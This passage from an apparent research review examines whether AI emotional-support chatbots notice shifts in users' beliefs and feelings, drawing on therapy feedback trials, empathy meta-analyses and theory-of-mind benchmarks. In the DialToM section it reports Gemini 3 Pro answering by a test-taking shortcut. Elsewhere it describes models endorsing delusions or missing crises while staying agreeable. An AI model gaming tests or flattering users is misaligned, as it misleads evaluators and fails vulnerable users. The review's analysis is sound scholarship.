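If missing a change makes support less helpful, pointing out the change to the supporter should make it more helpful. Lambert summarises five controlled trials of this idea, all from Lambert's own research programme. Clients completed the OQ-45 before each session. Software compared their score with the expected course for people who had started at a similar level, and the therapist received a colour-coded message, which was green if therapy was going as expected and yellow or red if the client was doing much worse than expected. In four of the five trials, the researchers randomly assigned clients to feedback or no feedback, and each therapist saw clients in both groups.

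The messages made little difference for clients who were on track, but for those who went off track, the effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.92. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the spread of individual outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve, these figures mean that the average off-track client whose therapist received feedback did better than 63% to 82% of those whose therapist did not. Lambert notes that comparisons between two real treatments usually find effects between 0 and 0.20.

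Fewer of the off-track clients ended therapy worse than they had begun it:

| Feedback on off-track clients | Share who ended therapy worse off |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| To the therapist | 15% |
| To the therapist and the client | 12% |
| To the therapist, with a problem-solving guide | 8% |

The guide covered possible reasons for the lack of progress and what therapists could do about each. Not every trial included every kind of feedback, so the differences between the lower rows are only suggestive. But they fit the idea that a supporter needs to know both that a change has happened and what to do about it.

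These trials are the best evidence for the fourth claim, but they have several weaknesses. Lambert's group developed the questionnaire and ran the trials, four of them at the same clinic. The trials measured therapists' success with the same questionnaire whose scores the therapists had seen. Feedback usually kept off-track clients in therapy for two or three more sessions, which may account for some of the benefit. Giving the feedback to clients as well greatly improved outcomes in one trial but had no effect in the next. All five trials date from 2006 or earlier, so their figures should not be treated as current estimates.

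They also tested much coarser tracking than the argument concerns. The therapists learned that a client's overall distress was rising over several weeks, but not what the client had come to believe or want. Nobody compared therapists who noticed a change in those beliefs or wants within a session with therapists who missed it. The closest evidence on changes within a session comes from Liu and colleagues, who found a modest preference for a chatbot that had learned to choose its strategies over one that picked them at random.

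### Being understood and feeling understood

Research on empathy in therapy seems to count against the whole argument. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) combined results from 59 groups of clients (3,599 people) and found that clients of more empathic therapists had better outcomes. The correlation was 0.31, so empathy accounted for about 9% of the differences in outcome.

The correlation between empathy and outcome depended on who judged the empathy. It was 0.32 when clients rated how well their therapist understood them, 0.25 for outside observers' ratings and 0.20 for therapists' ratings of themselves. When researchers measured how accurately therapists understood their clients, the correlation was 0.08, which is not statistically different from zero. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 82 groups and 6,138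 clients, and accuracy again predicted outcomes less well than any of the three kinds of rating. If clients benefit from feeling understood, a model might do just as well by giving them that feeling.

The 2011 figure for accuracy came from only five results, though the gap between it and the figure for clients' ratings was statistically significant. A more important limitation is that these results typically measured how well therapists understood their clients in general. A therapist filled in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, and researchers compared the answers with the client's own. A therapist could do well on this test but miss every change during a session, or do badly on it but notice the changes. In a finer method, clients watch a recording and report what they were experiencing at each point, but in 2011 Elliott and colleagues knew of no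 study that had related this kind of accuracy to the outcome of therapy.

Clients' ratings are also hard to interpret. An early review found that ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated at 0.62 with ratings of genuineness and at 0.53 with ratings of warmth and regard. Clients who say "my therapist understands me" may partly mean that they like their therapist. Clients who are getting better for other reasons may also credit the therapist.

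A later study, *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to measuring tracking. After each session, 93 clients rated their own emotions and their 62 therapists estimated those emotions. The therapists followed the rises and falls fairly well, but tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. When they misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client tended to report more symptoms before the next session.

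This is a correlation, and a client with worsening symptoms may be harder to read. But it suggests that accuracy matters when researchers measure it session by session. A chatbot that keeps consoling someone who has started to feel hopeful errs in the same direction as the therapists did.

### Whether steady warmth is enough

A critic can grant all this and still doubt that tracking is necessary. In Jones and Wirtz's experiment, a supportive listener improved people's feelings partly without reappraisal. Burleson thought that people reappraise by talking, so a supporter who keeps them talking might set off the change without knowing which belief had changed. People also already like the way language models write to them. *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2026) cites research in which GPT-4, an old model by now, received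 empathy ratings 31% higher than people did. And a model that is equally kind to everyone can't insult a user by wrongly concluding that they have changed.

However, ratings of empathy show how a reply comes across, and several studies have found that this differs from how much it helps. Participants in Batenburg and Das's experiment liked the comforting message that did not reduce their distress. That message was the same for everyone and mentioned no details of anyone's story, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots that respond to what the user wrote. *What can I say to help you?* (2026) examined 114 real conversations between strangers. Supporters who referred more to the other person, often by paraphrasing and asking questions, seemed more responsive. But people reported the greatest emotional improvement when their supporters talked more about themselves, often by disclosing something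 of their own.

Therapists often show understanding through empathic reflections, putting into words what the client seems to mean or feel. Language models can easily copy this technique. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples totaling 2,710 clients and found almost no relation (an average correlation of 0.02) between the use of reflections and outcomes, either in the next moment of the session or by the end of therapy.

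Elliott and colleagues think the quality of a reflection is what matters, and that this depends on its timing and on whether the therapist adjusts it when the client disagrees. They describe a session in which a therapist guessed at the self-criticism behind a client's feelings of failure. The client, whom they call Paula, was silent, sighed deeply, waited almost nine more seconds and then said "no". A therapist following her reactions would have seen the disagreement coming and backed off. A text chat would not show the silence or the sigh, and a politer user might have typed "I guess so".

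This explanation comes from close readings of transcripts, and Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research comparing skilful reflections with clumsy ones. Their numbers are equally consistent with reflections having little effect, however well a therapist times them.

Anvari and Wehbe make a different case against relying on warmth. They argue that a model that tries to be agreeable may endorse a delusion, and that it may miss signs of a crisis while keeping a gentle tone. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, but the point doesn't depend on how often these failures happen. A model that responds with the same warmth every time can't handle exceptional cases, because they need a different response. For a user who has had a bad day and wants company, though, steady warmth may well provide most of the benefit that any supporter could.

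### Asking instead of inferring

A supporter can ask someone whether their state has changed. The feedback trials support this objection, since every warning in them came from a client's answers to questions, and no therapist or computer had to infer a mental state from subtle signs.

But asking helps only if the supporter uses the answer. At the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, clients also completed the OQ-45 before every session. The centre did not send therapists warnings, and scores were often entered only after the session. Only 6 of the 70 notes from sessions with a client who had worsened mentioned the score. In Lambert's trials, the software compared each answer with the person's starting point and alerted the therapist when the difference was large. Keeping an estimate of the client's state and revising it in this way is tracking, with the client's own report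 as the evidence.

Asking has limits as well. A user who writes "I'm fine" to end the conversation may give the same answer to a direct question, and someone hiding a plan to harm themselves has a reason to lie. Asking after every message would soon become tiresome, so a supporter needs some idea of when the person's state might have changed to know when to ask. Still, a model that can ask at sensible moments and remember what the user said before needs to infer much less from the user's wording than the argument seemed to demand.

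### How much of the conclusion survives

The claim that a helpful model *must* track the user is too strong. The first four claims show at most that tracking makes support better, other things being equal, and they leave out the harm that a mistaken revision can do. The argument also needs the premise that the model's revisions do more good than harm.

A little arithmetic shows when that is likely. Let *p* be the chance that an apparent change is real, *B* the benefit of responding to a real change, and *C* the cost of responding to one that did not happen. Responding is worthwhile when

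p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Lambert reports that when the OQ-45 formula raised an alarm, the client went on to deteriorate only about one time in five. With *p* at 0.2, responding is worthwhile if the benefit when the alarm is right is more than four times the harm when it is wrong. A question such as "has this week been harder than last week?" does very little harm when it is unnecessary, so even an alarm that is usually wrong can justify asking it. Abruptly sending a sad but safe user to an emergency line does more harm, because they may feel misunderstood and stop writing. A model would need better evidence or a more serious danger before doing that.

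Tracking adds little when the user's needs are unlikely to change (low *p*), as in a short conversation about a bad day, or when the same reply would suit the user before and after the change (*B* close to zero). It matters most when a change would call for a different reply and a mistake would be harmful, above all when the user is getting worse or may be in danger. The human evidence is strongest for people who are getting worse. The argument is plausible for the milder case of a user who stops wanting comfort and starts wanting a plan, but there it rests mostly on reasoning about examples.

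The therapists in Hannan and colleagues' study correctly predicted whether 509 of 550 clients (93%) would get worse, but they missed 39 clients who did and raised two false alarms. They would have scored slightly higher by predicting that no client would get worse, even though that would have identified none of the clients who needed help. A model could also have high overall accuracy while missing rare, dangerous changes in users' mental states, so a useful test has to count separately how many of those changes it catches.

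## How well models notice that a mental state has changed

A language model can be good at naming what a person feels and still miss that the feeling has changed. Researchers test the first ability with snapshot questions, which are about a mental state at one moment, such as what a character believes in a given scene. They test the second with change questions, which are about whether, how or why that state differs from an earlier one. Xiao and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same stories in DynToM. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, did about as well as people on the snapshot questions and much worse on the change questions.

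### How DynToM works

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote the stories. The researchers first picked a location and two characters at random for each of 1,100 social contexts. The model planned what the main character would believe, feel, intend and do in each of five linked scenes, and what would cause each change. It then wrote the scenes, each with a short background paragraph and a few lines of dialogue. Four people rated the plans and scenes for coherence and plausibility, and the researchers discarded about one plan in seven and one scene in nine.

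Because the plan came first, every question has a recorded answer. Each context has 71 questions, for a total of 78,100. Twenty of the 71 are snapshot questions, one for each of the four states in each of the five scenes, such as "What is the belief of Angela Hwang in scenario 1?" The wrong options for that question also come from the plan and are her emotion, intention and action in that scene and her beliefs in the other four.

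One of the change questions is why a character called Melissa Decker feels a different emotion in the second scene than in the first. Melissa, who is in high school, starts out anxious because she thinks nobody expects her to succeed. Her friend Jerry tells her she has potential and later invites her to join a group project, and she grows more hopeful. The correct answer, out of sixteen options, is that a positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions.

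Ten graduate students answered 30% of the questions and got 77.7% right on average. The ten language models averaged 33.0%, and GPT-4o scored 64.0%.

| State | Snapshot questions: people | Snapshot questions: GPT-4o | Change questions: people | Change questions: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 44.5% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 91.7% | 78.7% | 45.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 51.9% |
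| Action | 76.7% | 95.1% | 76.3% | 55.6% |

Averaged over the four states, the students did about 6 points worse on change questions than on snapshots, and GPT-4o did 39 points worse.

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't describe newer models. The 33.0% average is not very informative even about that generation, because the two GPT-4 models and the two largest open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, averaged 54%, while the six smaller ones averaged 19%.

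### Where GPT-4o went wrong

To find the source of the errors, Xiao and colleagues grouped each question about a change with the questions it depends on, such as what Melissa believed in each of the two scenes. GPT-4o answered every question in a group correctly only 13–17% of the time, depending on the kind of mental state. In another 13–18% of groups, it identified the states correctly but got the change wrong. In at least half, it made mistakes on both the states and the change.

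In these figures, GPT-4o was right about the change roughly half the time when it had named all the states correctly, and less than a quarter of the time when it had not. Errors in naming therefore explain part of the problem, but GPT-4o also had trouble comparing two states that it had identified correctly.

However, the low share of fully correct groups is hard to reconcile with the main results. GPT-4o answered 92% of the emotion snapshots correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it should have named both emotions in a pair correctly about 84% of the time, but it did so in only 35% of the groups in this analysis. The groups probably contained more questions, or harder ones, than the researchers' example suggests. The 13–17% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many changes GPT-4o understood.

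GPT-4o also did worse on changes in the middle of a story. In stories with six scenes, its accuracy was 64% for the first transition, about 50% for the next two and 62% for the last two. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to language models' known difficulty using information from the middle of a long text. But length seems to matter at least as much as position. The dip was only about four points in the standard five-scene stories, while in seven-scene stories accuracy fell to 26% at the third transition and stayed at or below 34% after that.

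When the researchers cut the seven-scene stories off after the fourth scene, accuracy on the third transition rose from 26% to 47%, although the text describing that transition was the same. The later scenes had apparently interfered. In a support conversation, nothing comes after the user's latest message, so a model may track the most recent change more easily than one from half an hour earlier.

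Xiao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 61.1%. They attribute the drop to the model analysing each scene at length and then failing to compare the scenes. The detailed scores support this only in part. GPT-4o got worse on all four kinds of snapshot question, by about 4 points on average, even though these questions require no comparison. It lost only about 2 points on change questions and improved slightly on changes of emotion. Perhaps the extra reasoning led it to reinterpret feelings that the story had stated outright. Companies now train models to reason before answering, and this 2024 result from a single added instruction may not hold for those models.

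### Weaknesses in DynToM's design

DynToM's scenes often include direct descriptions of the character's feelings. For example, one background paragraph includes the statement that John "feels insecure about his educational background", and a snapshot question is then about what John feels. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest that models do well on such questions by matching words. Real users may not describe their feelings, so the high snapshot scores probably overstate how well GPT-4o would recognize what a real user feels.

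Some of the change questions have more than one defensible answer. After step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o explained the change in Melissa's emotion by choosing "Jerry's conversation influences her belief", which counted as wrong. In the background paragraph, however, a conversation with Jerry leads Melissa to believe that some people care about her, and this belief makes her more optimistic. GPT-4o's answer describes that cause quite well and fits D'Andrade's ordering, on which Xiao and colleagues based the stories. The students scored 77.7%, so people probably had trouble with some of the questions too.

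The prompt's formatting instructions are another likely cause of the lowest scores. The small version of DeepSeek-V2 got between 3% and 7% of the snapshot questions right. Guessing among eight options would give 12.5%, so a poor understanding of people cannot explain this result. The prompt told models to reply in a specific data format and listed the possible answers as "a, b, c or d", even though the question about Melissa has options up to p. A model that followed this list literally could never choose most of the options. GPT-4o ignored the list, but smaller models may have followed it or failed to produce the required format.

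More fundamentally, the model being tested observes the conversation but doesn't take part in it. In a support conversation, the user's mental state may change in reaction to the model's own last message, and the model has to notice the change without being asked.

Newer results on DynToM come mostly from small models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models on 3,000 of its questions, each with seven or eight options. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 35.7% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7%, close to the 22.3% Xiao and colleagues measured for the same Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, released in 2025, scored 13.0%, about what guessing would give.

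Llama's score rose to 32.6% when the researchers first showed it up to four other questions about the same story with their answers, so it could do better than its first score suggested. Qwen scored 7 points higher on questions about why and how a state changed than on questions about a state at a single moment, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern. The specialised system in *Beyond Large Language Models* recovered nearly all the intended answers on a small part of DynToM. These results don't show how well the leading general-purpose models of 2026 would do.

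### Losing the earlier belief

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* introduces DToM-Track, a test in which a character's mental state changes within one conversation, as a user's would in emotional support. Two copies of a Llama model play characters who each know something the other does not. Before each message, the model writes a thought that the other character does not see. At a planned point, one character changes their mind.

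In one conversation, a customer called Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and learns partway through that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The researchers then ask models what Alex believed before, what Alex believes now and when the belief changed. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

On questions about when the change happened, six models averaged 67.5%. They averaged 63.9% on the new belief but only 27.7% on the old one. Llama-3.3-70B did best on the old belief, at 40.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1%, well below chance. Llama-3.1-8B did much better on the other questions in the same format, so its low score, unlike DeepSeek-V2's scores on DynToM, probably doesn't come from a formatting problem. In the researchers' example, the new belief is one of the wrong answers to the question about the old belief, and a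 model that kept choosing it would score below chance.

A model that has lost track of the user's earlier belief can still reply to the current one, so this failure may do no harm in the next message. It matters when the model needs to know how the user came to their current belief. In the Friday meeting example, a user who calms down and then becomes frightened again might benefit from being reminded what reassured them earlier, which a model can't do if it has kept track of only the present fear.

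The scores for noticing changes are probably too high. The researchers told the characters to signal each update with phrases such as "Actually" or "Wait", which makes changes easier to spot. They also removed items in which no change was detectable, so a model that always reports a change would not lose points, although in a real conversation it would keep responding to changes that had not happened. The researchers did not test people for comparison, and people also find it hard to recall what someone used to think once they know what that person thinks now. All six models are old or small, and the newest large one is from 2024.

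### Keeping the outdated preference

Users often don't say when they start to want something different. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tests models on such unannounced changes over six months of simulated conversations. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant asks questions to help her think. She then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, including one that would have suited her before the promotion.

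Software recorded each simulated user's preferences and the events that changed them, and language models wrote conversations to match. The 4,245 questions cover 360 users, each with a history of about 4,300 messages. About a quarter of the conversation topics came from emotional support. A supporter has to get a user's preferred kind of reply right, though this preference is only one part of a mental state.

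All 25 models in the main experiment chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the four wrong options, but the average was only 29.2% of mistakes, compared with an expected 25%. Models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, where they still did badly. Stale readings, in which a model keeps an estimate that was once right, therefore explain a minority of the errors.

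Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, but Li and colleagues had deliberately made guessing harder by keeping only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the user's history. This removed questions whose options gave the answer away, but it also makes absolute scores hard to interpret, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful.

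In one of these comparisons, the researchers used shorter histories and asked about a preference within two weeks of the user last expressing it. This should have made the relevant messages easier to remember, but models now chose the outdated option in 47.7% of their mistakes. Reasoning did not seem to solve the problem either. In the main experiment, OpenAI's reasoning models chose the outdated option in 28.7% of their mistakes, compared with 29.9% for its other models.

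Li and colleagues also tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. With the full history, the models scored 28.5% and 63.5%. The researchers then kept only the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. The scores did not improve (27.0% and 58.0%). But when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points. This is the best evidence that recent models can fail to infer that a person has changed even when they have all the information they need.

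Inferring a new preference from an event is less certain in real life than in the test, though. In a check on 60 questions, three people judged each question after reading about the event and the old preference. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference on 87% of the questions, so people find these changes fairly natural. But Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned, and found that only 17.5% of the events substantially changed related preferences. An assistant that assumed a new preference after every such event would usually be wrong. Some reluctance to give up the old estimate is therefore reasonable, especially when the event is the only evidence.

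The DToM-Track and HorizonBench results seem to conflict, since models lose the old belief in DToM-Track but keep the old preference in HorizonBench. They probably differ because of how the change appears in the text. Alex explicitly corrects a mistaken belief, and the correction dominates the models' answers. The new chief executive never mentions her new preference, so her old one may be the clearest statement the model has. If this is right, a support model should do fairly well with a user who writes "actually, I don't want to talk about my feelings any more" and worse with one who just starts asking about practical steps.

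### Long-term support and stored memories

A companion product that searches its saved notes or old messages can miss the evidence that a user has changed. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten messages that best matched the question's keywords, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, while picking messages at random would have found it in 22.1%. Keyword search can miss these conversations because, for example, a message about a promotion has few words in common with a question about being respected or liked.

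A fixed profile of the user would not solve the problem. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues) compared 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user measured in several online discussions. Differences within the same person accounted for 74% of the variation, and differences between people for 26%. These figures don't measure how quickly someone changes during a single conversation, but they suggest that a note such as "anxious person" would often be a poor guide to the user's current state.

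Several tests from 2026 examine memory for emotional information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ES-MemEval specifically for long-term emotional support. It covers five abilities:

- extracting information from earlier conversations
- reasoning about time
- detecting conflicts
- abstaining when there is no basis for an answer
- modelling the user.

Detecting conflicts and reasoning about time are the abilities most relevant to noticing change. If a saved note says a user is dreading Friday's meeting and the user now writes that they are looking forward to it, a model that misses the conflict might treat both statements as true. A model that notices the conflict but can't work out which statement is current might trust the wrong one.

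*MemEmo* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested five memory systems on extracting emotional information, updating it, answering questions about it and detecting conflicts. The best combined score was 45%, but this covers all four tasks, so it does not show whether updating was the weak point. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026), which uses long autobiographical narratives, separates the problems more clearly. Looking up relevant passages mainly helped models with facts, and they still made mistakes when an explanation depended on what had happened over time.

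*A-MBER* (2026) tests something closer to what a supporter has to do. At a chosen point in a series of conversations, a model has to infer the user's current emotional state, identify which earlier events are relevant and explain its interpretation. Requiring this evidence makes it harder for a model to score well by picking a feeling that would suit almost anyone.

Models did worst on ANCHOR (Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026). Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *RealCompanion* that ANCHOR covers 2,008 conversations with 27 companion personas and three ways of setting up the companion's memory. Recall of the user's state was near chance with all three, so changing how the companion stored its memories was evidently not enough to fix the problem. However, ANCHOR mainly tests whether the companion's own personality stays consistent over time, so it should not be the only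 basis for judging how well models follow users.

Tests of long-term memory may also exaggerate how often a model needs old messages. Behnam and colleagues collected 27,218 messages from ten people's real relationships with an AI companion, which lasted up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the messages needed anything from outside the current thread. When one did, the earlier message was typically about 2,000 messages back. Two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages, so the exact figures may not apply to other users. Still, they suggest that a model can usually track a user from the current conversation, without stored notes. But a model that looks only at recent text will miss nearly all the old messages that do matter.

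### Comparing models with people's own reports

DynToM, DToM-Track and HorizonBench test whether models can follow the minds of fictional people, and the correct answers come from a script. Researchers can instead ask real people what they felt and compare a model's estimate with their reports.

In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, people described a situation they were dealing with and rated their own emotions. Bing Chat and other people then tried to estimate those ratings, and Bing Chat, by now an old system, was more accurate overall. This result is stronger evidence than a high score on DynToM's snapshot questions, because real people supplied the answers. But each person described their situation only once, so the study cannot show whether Bing Chat would have noticed a change in their emotions.

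*AttuneBench* (2026) extends the idea to whole conversations. People talk with one language model over several turns, and other models then infer how those people felt. The researchers score these inferences against the people's own judgements. They also compare the replies the models choose with the ones the people preferred, to find out whether models that read emotions well also respond well. The models being scored did not write the replies that the person was reacting to. A model might read these conversations accurately and still miss that its own reply had annoyed someone.

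To measure how well models notice change, researchers would need people to report their feelings several times during a conversation. Atzil-Slonim and colleagues did something similar with therapists and clients, but only once per session. With repeated reports, researchers could count how many real changes a model detects and how often it infers a change when the person feels the same as before. DynToM's average score doesn't provide either count, and DToM-Track leaves out the conversations needed for the second.

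People's reports of their own feelings are an imperfect standard. Liu and colleagues concluded that some seekers in ESConv had read the distress scale backwards. Stopping every few minutes to rate one's feelings may also change them, or at least interrupt the conversation. A user who hasn't yet noticed that they are becoming angry can't report it. Even so, these problems seem less worrying than relying on a language model to decide how an invented person would feel.

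### Tests for people and tests for users

In 2025, Qiaosi Wang and colleagues objected more broadly that many theory-of-mind tests for language models reuse tasks psychologists designed for humans, along with those tasks' existing weaknesses. They proposed more interactive tests that account for what users prefer, need and experience when they use a model.

The objection is clearest for the false-belief test. A psychologist who asks a child where the boy will look for his chocolate is studying how children develop, and the child's answer isn't meant to help the boy. But a user who confides in a chatbot wants help. If they have stopped worrying about Friday's meeting, they will notice when the model keeps telling them how frightening it must be, but they will care little whether the model can pick the correct description of their new belief from eight options.

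DynToM is less open to this criticism than a false-belief test, because Xiao and colleagues designed it for language models and focused it on changes in mental state. However, it still takes the form of a reading test. HorizonBench is closer to what Wang and colleagues want, since the model has to choose a reply that suits the user, but the user is simulated and cannot object to a bad choice.

A test designed around users' needs could also weight each missed change by the harm that missing it would do. DynToM gives the same credit for noticing that a character has become proud as for noticing that one feels overwhelmed. For a support model, missing that a user feels overwhelmed is usually worse than missing that they have become proud, and missing a turn towards despair is far worse than either.

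Users' ratings can't fully replace asking the model questions about the user's mental state, because users may feel understood by a model that has missed a change. When a conversation goes badly, these questions can also help show whether the model missed the change or noticed it and still replied badly.

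## Whether models use what they infer when they reply

A chatbot can recognise a user's mental state without using it in its reply. For example, if a user writes that they are tired of people telling them what to do, the chatbot might say that this sounds exhausting and then list five things to try.

In 2026, several research groups tested models on both recognition (naming a mental state) and application (using it to predict behaviour or choose a reply). Most found that models were far better at recognition. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure application, and some of the most striking figures come from questions that a supporter would never face.

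### Predicting how a conversation continues

Yadav and colleagues built DialToM from counselling sessions on subjects such as drinking and diet, support conversations from ESConv, and conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. For each mental state, GPT-4o wrote one right description and three wrong ones. The application task hides the conversation and shows only the six right descriptions and four possible continuations. One continuation is what the two people actually said next, and GPT-4o wrote the other three to fit wrong descriptions.

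On the support conversations, most models nearly always chose the right description, but few did much better than guessing at the right continuation, and several did worse:

| Model | Right description | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 13% |
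| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 17% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026.

A model that ignored the descriptions would be right about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 was right on 16% of 203 questions, which is too far below that to be chance, so something probably drew it towards the wrong options. It may have been the writing style. People wrote every right continuation and GPT-4o wrote every wrong one, so a model that favours tidy, model-written dialogue could score below chance even if it understood the seeker well.

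Some of the questions also seem to have no clear answer. In one published example, a seeker's former partner keeps opening new accounts to contact the seeker, who is exhausted, wants this to stop, and plans to consider blocking the person and asking friends to do the same. Nobody mentions blocking in any of the four continuations, where the supporter suggests a certified letter, a log of incidents, professional advice, or a professional or support group. The real supporter suggested the letter, but a model would find little in the seeker's mental state to predict that. Half of each continuation comes from the supporter, and the seeker's beliefs and wishes don't determine the supporter's ideas.

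The 22 people who checked the questions had trouble too. On support conversations, their agreement score was 0.26 for the real continuation and at least 0.84 for each invented one. Yadav and colleagues kept 203 of the 300 support questions after this check. To show the remaining questions were fair, they gave 20 to a professional counsellor, who got them all right without seeing the conversations. A co-author got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This is decent evidence that those 20 questions have answers, but they all came from the counselling sessions, so nobody has shown that a person can do the task on support conversations.

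A real supporter can also read what the user has written. When Yadav and colleagues restored this information for a sample of 100 questions from all three sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 28% to 43% with a summary of the conversation and to 65% with the full conversation. With the full conversation, GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and a small Mistral model 15.8%. The researchers conclude that these two models can't reason from mental states, but the experiment can't rule out that a preference for GPT-4o's wording produced the same scores.

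Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-5 does use the descriptions. They replaced the description of the seeker's mental state with a contradictory one, so that no continuation fitted, and added "none of the above" as an option. In the support sample, GPT-5 chose this option 79% of the time. When the descriptions were accurate, it wrongly chose it only 2% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often tell when a mental state ruled out all the continuations, even though it was poor at finding the right one among several plausible ones.

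Gemini 3 Pro's success is also hard to interpret. The instructions told every model to answer with a single letter, but reasoning models could work through the question first, while others, such as GPT-4.1, could not. This can't fully explain Gemini's score, because GPT-5 reasons too. In one published example of its reasoning, on a question about fruit juice and weight loss, Gemini wrote that the description in such datasets usually interprets the correct extract. It then looked for the client's reply that most closely echoed the stated belief. This method is useful on a multiple-choice test, but a supporter has no correct extract to look for. One example can't show how much of the 80% came from such reasoning.

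The comparison with ordinary people is the weakest part of the study. Three lay people answered 300 recognition questions from each source and got 24% right on the support conversations, which would put nearly every model far ahead of them. Yet the researchers had screened their workers by requiring at least 80% on questions of the same kind. At least two of the three were wrong on 228 of the 300 support questions, and they nearly always chose the same wrong option, so they were not guessing. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to cleverly written wrong answers, but an answer key that didn't match the options people saw would also explain why they agreed with one another and scored at chance.

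Trust was the hardest state for many of the stronger models to recognise. Across the three sources, GPT-5 scored 84% on trust and at least 95% on each of the other states. GPT-4.1 scored 78% on trust, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98%. Some of the options for trust differ only in degree, such as "trustworthy" and "moderately trustworthy", so vague wording may partly explain the lower scores. The errors still matter because a model that overestimates a user's trust may take "I guess so" as agreement.

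Choosing from four descriptions also makes recognition look easier than it is. When models had to write their own descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro scored them against ones written by people. GPT-5 got 1.8 out of 3 for making the same main point and 1.5 for being equally specific. A model supporting someone has to come up with its own description, and "the user feels stressed about work" is much less useful than "the user thinks the manager has already chosen who will go".

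### Missing ability or unused ability

A model that recognises a mental state but fails to apply it may be unable to reason from that state to behaviour, or it may be able to but only do so when prompted. A prompt might fix the second problem, but the first would need a better model.

Saxena and colleagues investigated this with SimpleToM, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues that uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%.

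Gu and colleagues devised the reminder they tested. The model first answers the question about what Mary knows. The researchers then repeat that question and the model's own answer before asking what she will do or whether her behavior was reasonable.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the person is aware of | 99.4% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Predicts what they will do | 28.9% | 50.7% | 69.6% |
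| Predicts it after a reminder | 63.2% | 62.0% | 74.8% |
| Judges whether it was reasonable | 26.2% | 74.0% | 3.1% |
| Judges it after a reminder | 34.0% | 85.4% | 17.6% |

Llama's overall score of 51.5% averages near-perfect recognition with very poor application, so that score alone would not have shown this gap. Reminding Llama only of the answer it had just given more than doubled its score on predicting behaviour, so much of its failure came from not using what it had already inferred. All three models are small, but Gu and colleagues had found the same effect in GPT-4o, a larger but now old model, whose score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%.

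The reminder helps partly by singling out Mary's ignorance of the mould as the mental state that matters. In a support conversation, the user may have expressed a dozen beliefs, and nobody tells the model which of them should shape the next reply. The character in the stories is also always unaware of the problem, so the right prediction is always that they will act as if nothing is wrong. A reminder that Mary doesn't know about the mould pushes a model towards that prediction, whether or not it reasons any better. Adding stories in which she has seen the mould would show whether the model's predictions change with what she knows.

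After the reminder, Llama and GPT-oss still scored well below chance when judging whether an action was reasonable. GPT-oss answered that Mary was unaware of the mould in every story of this kind, but almost always judged the resulting action unreasonable. A similar error could hurt users seeking emotional support. A user who lent money to a friend without knowing that the friend gambled needs a supporter who judges the loan by what the user knew then. If a model instead relies on what came out later, it may imply that the user should have known better.

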